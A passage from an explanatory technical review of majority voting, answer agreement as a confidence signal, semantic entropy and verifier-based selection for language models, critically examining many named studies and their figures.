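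On Com2Sense, the vote lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 62.5% to 38.9%, and two other models fell by similar amounts. For GPT-OSS-20B to drop that far, single samples must have been right at least 39% of the time, on average, on the questions the vote got wrong. Votes that close should often have had a different winner when the researchers polled the models again at another temperature, but the winner changed in only 1.5% of cases. The 39% and 1.5% figures are hard to reconcile, and the averages and the votes may not cover the same set of responses. The drops are therefore poor evidence that voting does harm.

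Across all four sources, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the leading answer in 2.9% of the 1,575 combinations of model and question. A change of temperature reversed the winner in the worked example with openings A, B and C, but the prompts here asked for just "yes" or "no", with no reasoning beforehand. For a one-token answer, temperature changes the size of the lead but not which answer has it, so this stability is expected. This result does not show that answers would be equally stable after several hundred tokens of reasoning.

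Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that voting works in mathematics because a verifier can filter out wrong answers, but this cannot explain Wang and colleagues' results, since their method used no verifier. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also describe two-answer questions as the most favourable case for voting, although in one respect these are the least favourable, because the errors cannot be split among several wrong answers. PaLM's improvement on BoolQ came with written reasoning, which gave the samples more ways to differ. The newer experiment shows that voting adds little to short yes/no answers, but not that it fails wherever there is no verifier.

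### Four commercial models on 100 problems

Most of these experiments used small or old models, but *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested four leading models of late 2025 on 100 GSM8K problems. The scores are percentages.

| Model | One sample | Vote of 5 | Vote of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 90 | 86 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81 | 86 | 83 |
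| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 98 | 99 | 98 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain with five samples is statistically significant (p = 0.031), and it is no longer significant with 20. The fall for Claude Opus 4.5 is well within what chance could produce (p = 0.581). Mehta nevertheless attributes it to "overthinking", suggesting that the model second-guesses itself when generating several solutions. But each solution comes from a separate run, so the model cannot see the others and reconsider them.

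The low starting scores are also suspicious. The later version of GPT-3 reached 78% on GSM8K with majority voting in 2022, and it would be surprising if GPT-5.2 did no better on school mathematics with a single answer. Mehta cut off responses at 1,024 tokens and extracted answers with a program that looked for typical answer phrases and otherwise took the last number in the text. Correct solutions may have been marked wrong because they were too long or ended in an unexpected way.

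Another measurement suggests the procedure was faulty. Mehta recorded how often the model's reasoned answer differed from its answer when told to reply with only a number. For Claude Opus 4.5, the two differed 27% of the time with one sample per problem and 89% with five. Drawing more samples from the same distribution cannot change the average rate of disagreement like this, so something else must have differed between the two conditions. The experiment is weak evidence that voting helps GPT-5.2, and weaker evidence that it harms Claude.

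### Whether a lost vote means the model lacks the answer

Comparisons of this kind can establish how often the majority answer is right and whether it is right more often than a single answer. A wrong majority answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model doesn't know the right one. On GSM8K, PaLM failed 43.5% of the questions with greedy decoding, but got at least two fifths of those right by voting with the same prompt. Greedy decoding was therefore an incomplete test of what the model knew, and voting may be just as incomplete.

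Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often the correct answer was present but outvoted. They gave 150 recent competition problems to three open reasoning models and drew 16 samples for each. The majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases, and the correct answer appeared at least once in 87.7%, so the samples contained it in 43% of the cases where the vote was wrong. Yang and colleagues found something similar in their much smaller models. When the vote replaced a correct greedy answer with a wrong one, the correct answer was still among the five samples 42–67% of the time.

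A correct answer among the samples doesn't prove knowledge either. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. Lucky guesses are much less likely on competition problems, where the answer can be any number in a large range. Ma and Zhang's figure is therefore better evidence that the models could sometimes solve problems on which their majority answer was wrong.

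The researchers also had each model write programs to solve the same problems. When at least six of eight programs agreed on an answer that differed from the majority answer of the written solutions, they switched to the programs' answer. This corrected about 2.6 answers per 100 cases and made no correct answers wrong. The models had help with the corrected problems because the computer did the calculations, but they were able to set these problems up correctly even though the majority answer from their written solutions was wrong.

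In the remaining 57% of lost votes, none of the 16 samples contained the correct answer. The model might still produce it if sampled more times, since an answer with a 5% probability in each sample fails to appear in 16 samples 44% of the time.

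## Studies of whether agreement predicts correctness

Without an answer key, developers can't check whether the most common answer is correct, but they can still measure the agreement rate, the share of samples that gave that answer. An answer that wins 95 of 100 samples seems more likely to be correct than one that wins 40. Developers already use the agreement rate as a measure of confidence to decide when a system should withhold an answer or pass the question to a more expensive model.

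The agreement rate is a good measure of confidence if it is calibrated and discriminates between right and wrong answers. It is calibrated if it matches accuracy, so that the majority answer is right on about 80% of the questions where 80% of the samples agree. It discriminates if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which AUROC measures. A score can have one property without the other. For example, if 70% of the samples agree on every question and the majority answer is right on 70% of the questions, the agreement rate is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

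### Calibration on factual and scientific questions

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, using SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. They asked several OpenAI models each question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped identical answers, and compared the frequency of the most common answer with its accuracy. For every model, more frequent answers were more often correct. For o1-preview, the best calibrated model, frequency and accuracy were roughly equal. The models consistently overstated their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage.

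The question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. This removed questions those models always get right, so they probably look more overconfident in these results than they would on ordinary trivia. Counting only identical strings as the same answer has the opposite effect, because it splits one answer among several spellings and lowers its measured frequency.

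In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied when this calibration appears, testing models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models, which have only learned to predict the next token, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Calibration was unreliable when base models wrote out their reasoning first, and in models trained further to follow instructions.

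Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation starts from how base models learn. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on certain questions, but that answer is right for only 60% of them. Making those answers slightly less probable would improve the model's predictions of its training text, so training should already have removed the mismatch. This argument requires that the model can in effect predict its own answer distribution before it starts writing. That is plausible for a one-word answer, but harder when the answer depends on several hundred tokens of reasoning not yet written. Nakkiran and colleagues proved part of the argument and supported the rest with experiments. If they are right, the frequencies of a base model's short answers reflect information the model already has about its own uncertainty.

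Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared four measures of confidence after long written reasoning and found that only agreement among final answers was well calibrated. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on seven sets of science and mathematics questions, with 10 samples per prompt. The models' stated confidence was high almost regardless of accuracy, and so was the probability they gave to "True" when asked whether their own answer was correct. A measure that multiplied token-level scores was near zero for every long answer.

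Two features of the design may make agreement look like a better predictor of correctness than it is. On multiple-choice questions, the models judged each option separately as correct or incorrect. A model that rejected every option would be right on 75% of those judgements, so the task is easier than choosing one answer. Also, one of the summary statistics was the correlation between agreement and accuracy, which would be perfect even if answers with 60%, 80% and 100% agreement were right only 30%, 40% and 50% of the time. Müller and colleagues' plots are better evidence because they compare agreement with accuracy directly, but they do not explain the conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' results. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset,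 but does not treat agreement as a probability of being correct.

### Agreement when other signals fail

Agreement can be useful without being calibrated, especially when no other signal works. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small on-device language model that Apple makes available to app developers. The model's stated confidence averaged about 99%. The table gives the AUROC of three signals for telling its right answers from its wrong ones on trivia questions and school mathematics.

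| Signal | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

The signals that need only one response were mostly useless. Agreement takes five times as much computation, but it was the only signal that worked on both tasks.

Pandey and colleagues then withheld an answer whenever the samples disagreed. Accuracy on the questions still answered rose from 43% to 83%. On questions with a false premise, such as a request for a property of something that does not exist, the share of confident made-up answers fell from 75% to 3%. The model must usually have made up a different answer each time, because matching answers would not have been withheld.

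### Semantic entropy

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding confabulations in free text. A confabulation is an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with the random draws used in sampling. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the correct variant of a protein and sometimes a different one.

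1. Sample. Draw ten answers to the same question at temperature 1.
2. Group by meaning. A second language model judges whether each answer implies the other. If the implication holds in both directions, the two answers go into the same group. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together as answers to a question about the capital of France.
3. Compute the entropy. If p_c is the share of the samples in group c, the semantic entropy is −Σ p_c ln p_c, summed over the groups.

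The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all mean different things. If six answers agree and the other four share a second meaning, it is 0.67. If six agree and the other four all differ, it is 1.23. The agreement rate is 60% in both cases, so entropy also reflects how scattered the minority is. This formula is the simpler version, which only counts samples. The main version also uses token probabilities, and the two performed about equally well.

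Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and question set, covering trivia, life sciences and simple mathematics. It predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that counted every wording as a different answer, 0.698 for the model's judgement of its own answer, and 0.687 for a probe. Grouping answers by meaning therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.1. However, on a question about when a television service launched, the method counted "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, so it flagged a confabulation even though the two dates were compatible.

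The researchers took their results to mean that language models are better at "knowing what they don't know" than earlier work had suggested, although the models "don't know they know". The model has no access to the other nine answers when it generates each one, and a separate program computes the entropy afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that variation in the model's answers helps predict its errors, but not that the model can recognize them.

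Farquhar and colleagues also limited their claim to arbitrary errors. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it on every run, and they did not expect semantic entropy to help in such cases.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied those cases. They drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 and called a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 15 had the same meaning as that answer, and an inconsistent error if any differed. They then tested how well several methods could separate each kind of error from correct answers.

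When Llama-3.1-8B answered a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for detecting inconsistent errors and 0.46 for detecting self-consistent ones. Across four models and two question sets, its AUROC for self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54.

A result below 0.5 sounds worse than it is, because it follows almost directly from the definition. If all the samples mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, and no correct answer can have a lower one. A correct answer can only tie with the error, which counts as half a success, or look less certain. If 92% of the correct answers also have an entropy of 0, the AUROC is 0.46. (Two of the eight results were slightly above 0.5, so the samples or the grouping probably differed a little between defining the errors and testing the method.)

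Tan and colleagues compared nine models from two families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors overall, but checking for disagreement between samples misses a larger share of them.

Other signals failed less badly on the same errors. When the researchers asked each model whether its answer was true, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.75. So a model can give a wrong answer on every run and still tend to rate it lower than its correct answers. A self-consistent error also doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact, since the model may answer correctly when the question is worded differently. Tan and colleagues did not determine the causes, but suggested misconceptions in the training data and biases from later training.

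Strong models normally give nearly unanimous answers to questions they find easy. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports tests in which models answered each question on the American law school admission exam five times. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were unanimous on 89–97% of the questions, and when they chose a wrong answer, they typically chose it all five times. On 1,037 practice questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made none of them wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 98% of the practice questions right, so its agreement rate was close to its overall accuracy. Agreement still could not be used to identify most of its remaining errors, because the five samples agreed on those too.

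### Hard multiple-choice questions

On harder questions, high agreement can be common even when accuracy is poor. Ding (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and AIME competition problems. Ding measured the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

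The largest model, GPT-4.1, had the most consistent answers, but its agreement was the least useful for predicting correctness. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly less often than the 52% across all cases.

The models in this comparison were not asked to write out their reasoning. Asking the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to do so reduced the error rate among its high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. The participants did not record exact model versions, and some GPQA questions may have a wrong answer key. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did, 89% against 82%, although both models answered 48% of the questions correctly.

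Some of this agreement may come from a preference for a position in the list rather than for an answer. Ding took 48 GPQA questions, put the options in two new random orders, and drew 50 samples for each order. If the samples agree because of what an option says, that option should remain the most common choice wherever it appears. This happened on only 35% of the questions for the mini model and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time, whatever it contained, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. Fifty samples with the options in a fixed order cannot show whether the model is favoring an answer or a position.

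Shuffling also lowered the mini model's majority accuracy from 50% to 29%. This is weaker evidence because the margins of error overlap, and because a preference for certain positions wouldn't be expected to cause such a drop when the correct answers were already spread evenly over the four letters before the shuffle. The drop could be chance, or the model may have seen some of the questions during training with their answers in the original order.

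Getting a second model to agree does not solve the problem either. Ding put the same questions to three of Anthropic's Claude models, with 10 samples each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as often as their general preferences would predict. Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. In their study, a second model consistently repeated only 9.6% of the first model's self-consistent errors. But the denominator of that percentage includes questions the second model got right, so the two results do not contradict each other.

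Ding found that stopping as soon as a consensus appeared cut the average number of samples on these benchmarks from 50 to about 20 without raising the error rate. Agreement is less helpful for deciding when to trust a vote. Bahuguna likewise found that agreement did not predict which GPQA questions benefit from voting.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Ding did not test reasoning models, which are difficult to compare with ordinary models because the two usually differ in training as well. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem with Qwen3, an open model that uses the same parameters to answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Althoubi tested the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with four other models, on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. Each configuration answered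 each problem eight times at temperature 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples.

The study measures how often a model's wrong answers coincide. If n of the samples for a problem are wrong, and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, the collision index is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

C is the probability that two wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose two of eight samples are correct, four give the wrong answer 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. Then n, the number of wrong samples, is 6, and C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six wrong samples gave 12, C would be 1. If they all differed, C would be 0, and only then would the correct answer win outright with its two votes.

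The table gives the average collision index, first with reasoning off and then with it on. AMC is another mathematics competition, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
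| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent coin flips, this would happen about once in a thousand tries, but they are not fully independent because they involve only two sets of parameters.

Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the averages in the two modes cover different problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 117 problems with reasoning off, but on only 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes had at least two wrong samples. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems to use, and the tenth had too few.

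The collision index would rise if reasoning pushed different mistakes towards the same answer, as the name "concentration" may suggest. It would also rise if reasoning removed random slips, which tend to produce different wrong answers, and left misunderstandings that lead to the same wrong answer each time.

### Why concentrated errors barely change the benefit of voting

Voting removed a similar share of errors with and without reasoning, although it should remove fewer if wrong answers coincide more often. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% with reasoning off and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it on. The gain was about three times as large with reasoning off, but there were also about three times as many errors to correct. Voting therefore removed 32% of the errors with reasoning off and 31% with it on. The average share removed was 25% for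 both the four reasoning models and the four non-reasoning models.

The explanation involves the problems on which fewer than half of the samples are correct. The spread of wrong answers can decide the vote only on these problems, and only if at least one sample is correct, since otherwise the vote cannot succeed. Reasoning reduced the share of these problems from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, and the share fell in all ten comparisons.

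Concentration probably makes a correct vote less likely on the problems that remain in this group. When at least one sample but fewer than half were correct, Qwen3-8B's vote was right 13% of the time with reasoning off and 7% with it on. The pooled difference across all the models could still be due to chance (p = 0.10).

Such wins are rare in both modes, so losing some of them has little effect on accuracy. On MATH-500, fewer than half of the 8B model's samples were correct on 11.4% of the problems with reasoning off and on 3.4% with it on. The vote's error rates were almost the same, at 10.6% and 3.6%. Accuracy after voting therefore depends mostly on how many problems have mostly wrong samples, and hardly at all on how the wrong answers to those problems are spread. Reasoning leaves fewer of these problems but makes the vote harder to win on them, and on this benchmark voting removes about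 the same share of errors in both modes.

The balance does not hold in general. On the other four benchmarks combined, voting removed 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the other models. All the models were open and had at most 32 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen3 versions allowed a comparison with identical parameters. The factor of 2.7 is specific to eight samples per problem.

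Agreement also remained a good signal of correctness in these experiments. With reasoning off, the 8B model's agreement rate had an AUROC of 0.95 on MATH-500 and 0.87 on the other benchmarks together. With reasoning on, the figures were 0.92 and 0.81. The 32B model showed the same small decline, though not on every benchmark.

### Votes weighted by confidence

When a confident majority of samples is wrong, giving some samples more weight than others might correct the vote. Wang and colleagues had little success with weights based on token probabilities. Althoubi tried a wider range of weights, using seven methods. Six each used one kind of signal, such as response length, hedging words like "maybe", or a probe, and the seventh combined all six. The methods were tested on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction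 for the number of tests. Before the correction, five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

Weighting failed mainly because it rarely changed the winning answer. If one answer has six votes and another has two, the second wins only if its samples have more than three times the average weight of the first's. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer in 98.5% of 65,576 cases. In the other 1,010, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

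This also limits what the test can establish, because the 1,010 cases are spread over 280 combinations. That is fewer than four each on average, usually too few for a significant result even if the weights contain useful information. The study supports the conclusion that weighting makes little practical difference with eight samples more strongly than the conclusion that confidence signals are worthless. The average improvement was 0.6 percentage points on AIME and 0.15 on MATH-500. Althoubi did not test methods that discard doubtful samples before the vote.

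In the combined method for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the answer tokens counted in favour of an answer when reasoning was off and against it when reasoning was on. Althoubi suggests that a chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer before the model writes it down, so the probability at that point reflects how firm the commitment is, not whether the answer is correct.

### Why the result depends on the questions

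Part of the difference between question sets comes from guessing. Gemma-3-12B was right on 38.6% of its GPQA answers, where random guessing would give 25%. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest evenly among four options, it knew about 18%, and 53% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. No score based on the model's output can separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so Althoubi calculates that the best possible AUROC is about 0.735 (0.47 + 0.53/2). The model's agreement rate had an AUROC of 0.605, which is still weak, but less so than if the best possible score were 1.

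The more general reason is that AUROC compares questions where the modal answer is right with questions where it is wrong. Khanbayov and Kurban show that agreement can therefore do well on one set of questions and no better than chance on another. Suppose a model gives its modal answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 on two questions where that answer is right, and 0.5 and 0.4 on two where it is wrong. The AUROC is 1. Replacing the question at 0.5 with one where the model repeats a common misconception 95% of the time lowers the AUROC to 0.5, although the model has not changed.

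The agreement rate measures how concentrated a model's answers are for a given prompt and temperature. High agreement is a useful sign of correctness on trivia and school mathematics, where many errors are inventions or slips that vary between runs. It was a poor sign for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, where the wrong options are plausible. A unanimous vote on a question is good evidence that the model is not making up a new answer each time, but it doesn't show whether the answer the model has learned is correct.

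## Experiments that select an answer with a verifier

Majority voting rejects a correct answer that appears in only a few samples if a wrong answer appears more often. A verifier can still select the correct answer because it scores each sample on its content, not on how many other samples give the same answer.

### Coverage and selection

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N samples, can fail in two ways. Either none of the N samples is correct, or the verifier chooses a wrong sample even though a correct one is available. Its accuracy is therefore a product of two factors:

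accuracy = coverage × P(the chosen sample is correct, given that at least one is)

The second factor is the selection rate. The same split applies to a majority vote, which also selects an answer. In Ma and Zhang's experiment with competition problems, the vote was correct in 89% of the cases where at least one sample was correct.

Suppose 3 of 100 samples give the correct answer, 60 give the same wrong answer, and the other 37 are scattered. The vote returns the most common wrong answer. A sound checker, which accepts every correct solution and no wrong one, rejects 97 samples and returns one of the other three. If the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.03 on each run, 100 samples have a 95% chance of including it, so the checker succeeds 95% of the time and the vote almost never does.

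Small flaws in the checker matter a great deal when correct samples are this rare. If it also accepts 5% of the wrong solutions, about five of them pass along with the three correct ones, and a random choice among these is right only about 40% of the time. Drawing more samples doesn't improve that rate, because the numbers of correct and wrong solutions accepted grow in proportion.

### Tests and proof checkers

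Programming and formal mathematics come closest to having a sound checker. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how the share of problems solved by at least one sample grows with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in software projects, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. The study used the same tests to select successful attempts and to grade them, so the 56% applies only to a user who already has a full set of tests.

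Tests can also be wrong. Brown and colleagues found that the tests for 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same code. With 250 attempts, a faulty solution is more likely to pass such a test at least once, although leaving these problems out gave similar results. For 35 of 122 programming contest problems, the tests rejected solutions known to be correct, sometimes because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. A proof checker such as Lean avoids these faults by checking every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

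*Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) gives an example in which both coverage and selection matter. A version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a school programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system generated many programs and chose 50 using the contest's public tests, further tests written by the model, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while random choices would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and only the contest's grader to select among them, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

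### Trained verifiers

No program can check the answers to most questions, so researchers train a model to do it. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this before self-consistency existed, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and created the GSM8K problem set for it. They trained a version of GPT-3 on the problems, drew 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model to predict the label. On new problems, the system returned the highest-scoring of 100 solutions. A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one. OpenAI reported that the system scored 55% on a test on which a small group of 9- to 12-year-olds scored 60%.

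Labels based on the final answer mark bad reasoning as correct when it happens to reach the right number, and they don't show where a solution went wrong. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues therefore paid people to judge individual steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), and collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Their verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Three steps rated 0.99, 0.95 and 0.20 give a score of 0.19, so one doubtful step can give a solution a low rank.

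The step-level verifier chose the correct answer to 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, and its lead over majority voting widened as the number of samples grew. A verifier trained only on final answers was only slightly better than majority voting. The researchers also tested all three methods on recent American school exams, with 100 samples per question. The table gives accuracy in percent.

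| Exam | Majority vote | Final-answer verifier | Step-level verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 80.0 | 68.9 | 86.7 |
| AP Chemistry | 71.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
| AP Physics | 82.2 | 77.8 | 86.7 |
| AMC | 32.8 | 49.1 | 53.2 |
| All 234 questions | 61.3 | 63.8 | 72.9 |

The final-answer verifier did worse than the vote on all three AP exams, so it must have rejected some correct answers that most samples agreed on. It did much better than the vote on the AMC competition, where the most common answer was usually wrong. The step-level verifier did best everywhere, though it beat the vote by only two to five questions on each AP exam. On MATH, it regularly picked correct solutions to problems the model solved in only a few percent of its attempts, much like the example with 3 correct samples out of 100.

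Other trained verifiers have been far less successful at this. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing among Llama-3-8B's solutions to 128 MATH problems: a majority vote, the highest score from an existing scoring model, and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The selection rate therefore fell from 49% to 42%. The problems that became solvable with more samples had very few correct solutions, which these methods could not find. Lightman and colleagues trained their verifier specifically on mathematics and on solutions from the model it would judge, which probably explains much of the difference.

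Weighted votes level off for the same reason as plain ones. With enough samples, the winner is the answer whose probability multiplied by its average score is highest. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.40 and an average score of 0.7, while a wrong answer has 0.45 and 0.5. The products are 0.28 and 0.225, so the correct answer wins the weighted vote, although it would lose a plain one. But a correct answer with probability 0.03 can beat a wrong one with 0.60 only if its average score is more than 20 times as high. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of a weighted vote converges to a limit, and that this limit is higher than the plain vote's if the scoring model gives correct solutions higher scores on average. The limit can still be far below coverage.

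OpenAI published the clearest comparison of a single sample, a vote and a verifier. On the 2024 AIME exams, o1 averaged 74% with one sample, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 samples. Voting removed about a third of the single-sample errors, and ranking removed almost three quarters. Ranking also used more samples than voting, but the result of a vote usually changes little after the first hundred samples, so most of the improvement over voting probably came from the scoring function. The two exams have only 30 problems in total, so the difference between 83% and 93% is about three problems.

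The scoring function could choose only from answers that o1 had written, so o1 must have produced the correct answer at least once on at least 93% of the problems, on average. But the correct answer was the most common one on only about 83%. OpenAI reported no result for the scoring function on GPQA Diamond. Voting raised o1's score on that benchmark from 77.3% to 78.0%, but slightly lowered its score on the biology questions.

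### How a flawed verifier selects convincing errors

A larger set of samples contains more correct solutions, but it is also more likely to contain a mistake that the verifier can't detect. Suppose 30% of a model's samples are correct, and the verifier scores each of them 0.9. It scores nearly all wrong solutions below 0.5, but one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that it scores 0.99. Best-of-N then succeeds only if the samples include a correct solution and no wrong solution scored 0.99.

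| Samples | Coverage | Accuracy of best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 96% |
| 100 | 100% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0% |

This verifier is right about almost every sample. Best-of-N still fails with 10,000 samples because it returns the highest-scoring one, and a set that large almost certainly contains a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly.

Cobbe and colleagues saw the beginning of such a decline when the accuracy of their 6-billion-parameter system improved up to 400 samples and then started to fall. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They got better results by taking a majority vote among several of the highest-scoring solutions. The best number to include was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. Voting would also work in the example above with 1,000 samples, since one or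 two high-scoring wrong solutions can't outvote 28 correct ones.

Not every learned verifier gets worse in this range. Lightman and colleagues used up to 1,860 samples per problem, and their step-level verifier's lead over the vote was still growing. More samples help if the best score among the correct solutions rises faster than the best score among the wrong ones. A verifier's average accuracy on individual solutions isn't enough to predict this, because it depends little on the few solutions with the highest scores.

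### Models that check their own answers

A developer can also use the same model to write and judge the solutions. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, tested this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in three steps.

1. Generate. The model writes 200 solutions to a problem.
2. Check. In separate runs, the model rewrites each solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, looks for errors, and decides whether the answer is correct. The share of favourable decisions is the solution's score.
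3. Compare. If the best scores are nearly equal and the answers differ, the model compares the solutions in pairs, finds where they diverge, and decides which is right.

The table gives the number of correct answers. LiveBench is a benchmark with regularly updated questions.

| Method | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
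| Vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote of 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Self-verification, 200 samples | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Self-verification did best on all four benchmarks, while voting over 200 solutions and over 1,000 gave almost the same results. Each score comes from a single run, so the differences on AIME and MATH are uncertain. The 22 extra correct answers on LiveBench Reasoning are stronger evidence. Self-verification also takes much more computation than voting. In the scaling experiments, the model checked each of the 200 solutions 50 times, or 10,000 checks per problem.

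Zhao and colleagues found that models were very poor at checking answers without such detailed instructions. Even with them, the model tended to approve too many solutions. On MATH, its three best-rated solutions had an average score of nearly 90%. Without the pairwise comparisons, self-verification got 457 problems right, three fewer than the vote. The model can find a mistake more easily when it compares two conflicting solutions than when it checks a single one, because the conflict indicates where to look.

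They also tested whether a larger pool of samples confuses the verifier. To separate this from the growth in coverage, they looked only at problems with at least one correct sample. The verifier selected a correct solution more often as they added samples, up to 200. They suggest this happens because correct solutions vary in quality, and a larger pool is more likely to contain a rigorous one that is easy to verify. This result is compatible with the decline that Cobbe and colleagues observed above 400 samples, because the best correct solution can improve faster than the best wrong one at first, and a rare convincing error may appear only later.

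### Recognizing a fact and producing it

Self-verification helps only if a model can recognize correct answers that it doesn't usually give. Checking a solution to a mathematical problem can be easier than finding one. A fact such as the name of a capital has no steps to check, but Davidson and colleagues suggest that recognizing it may still be easier than producing it, because the model chooses only between "yes" and "no" rather than from its whole vocabulary.

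In their experiments with invented facts, they also tested how well the two abilities survive further training on unrelated facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize those facts declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher value, especially in the larger models. A model can therefore still recognize a fact that it has stopped producing. Best-of-N cannot recover such a fact, because the verifier can only select an answer that appears among the samples.

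GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real data from 2002 to 2024. For recent values of widely reported figures, such as closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, the models could both state and recognize the right number. For older or less widely reported figures, they could often only recognize it, or do neither. For winning lottery numbers, they were not fully reliable at both in any year.

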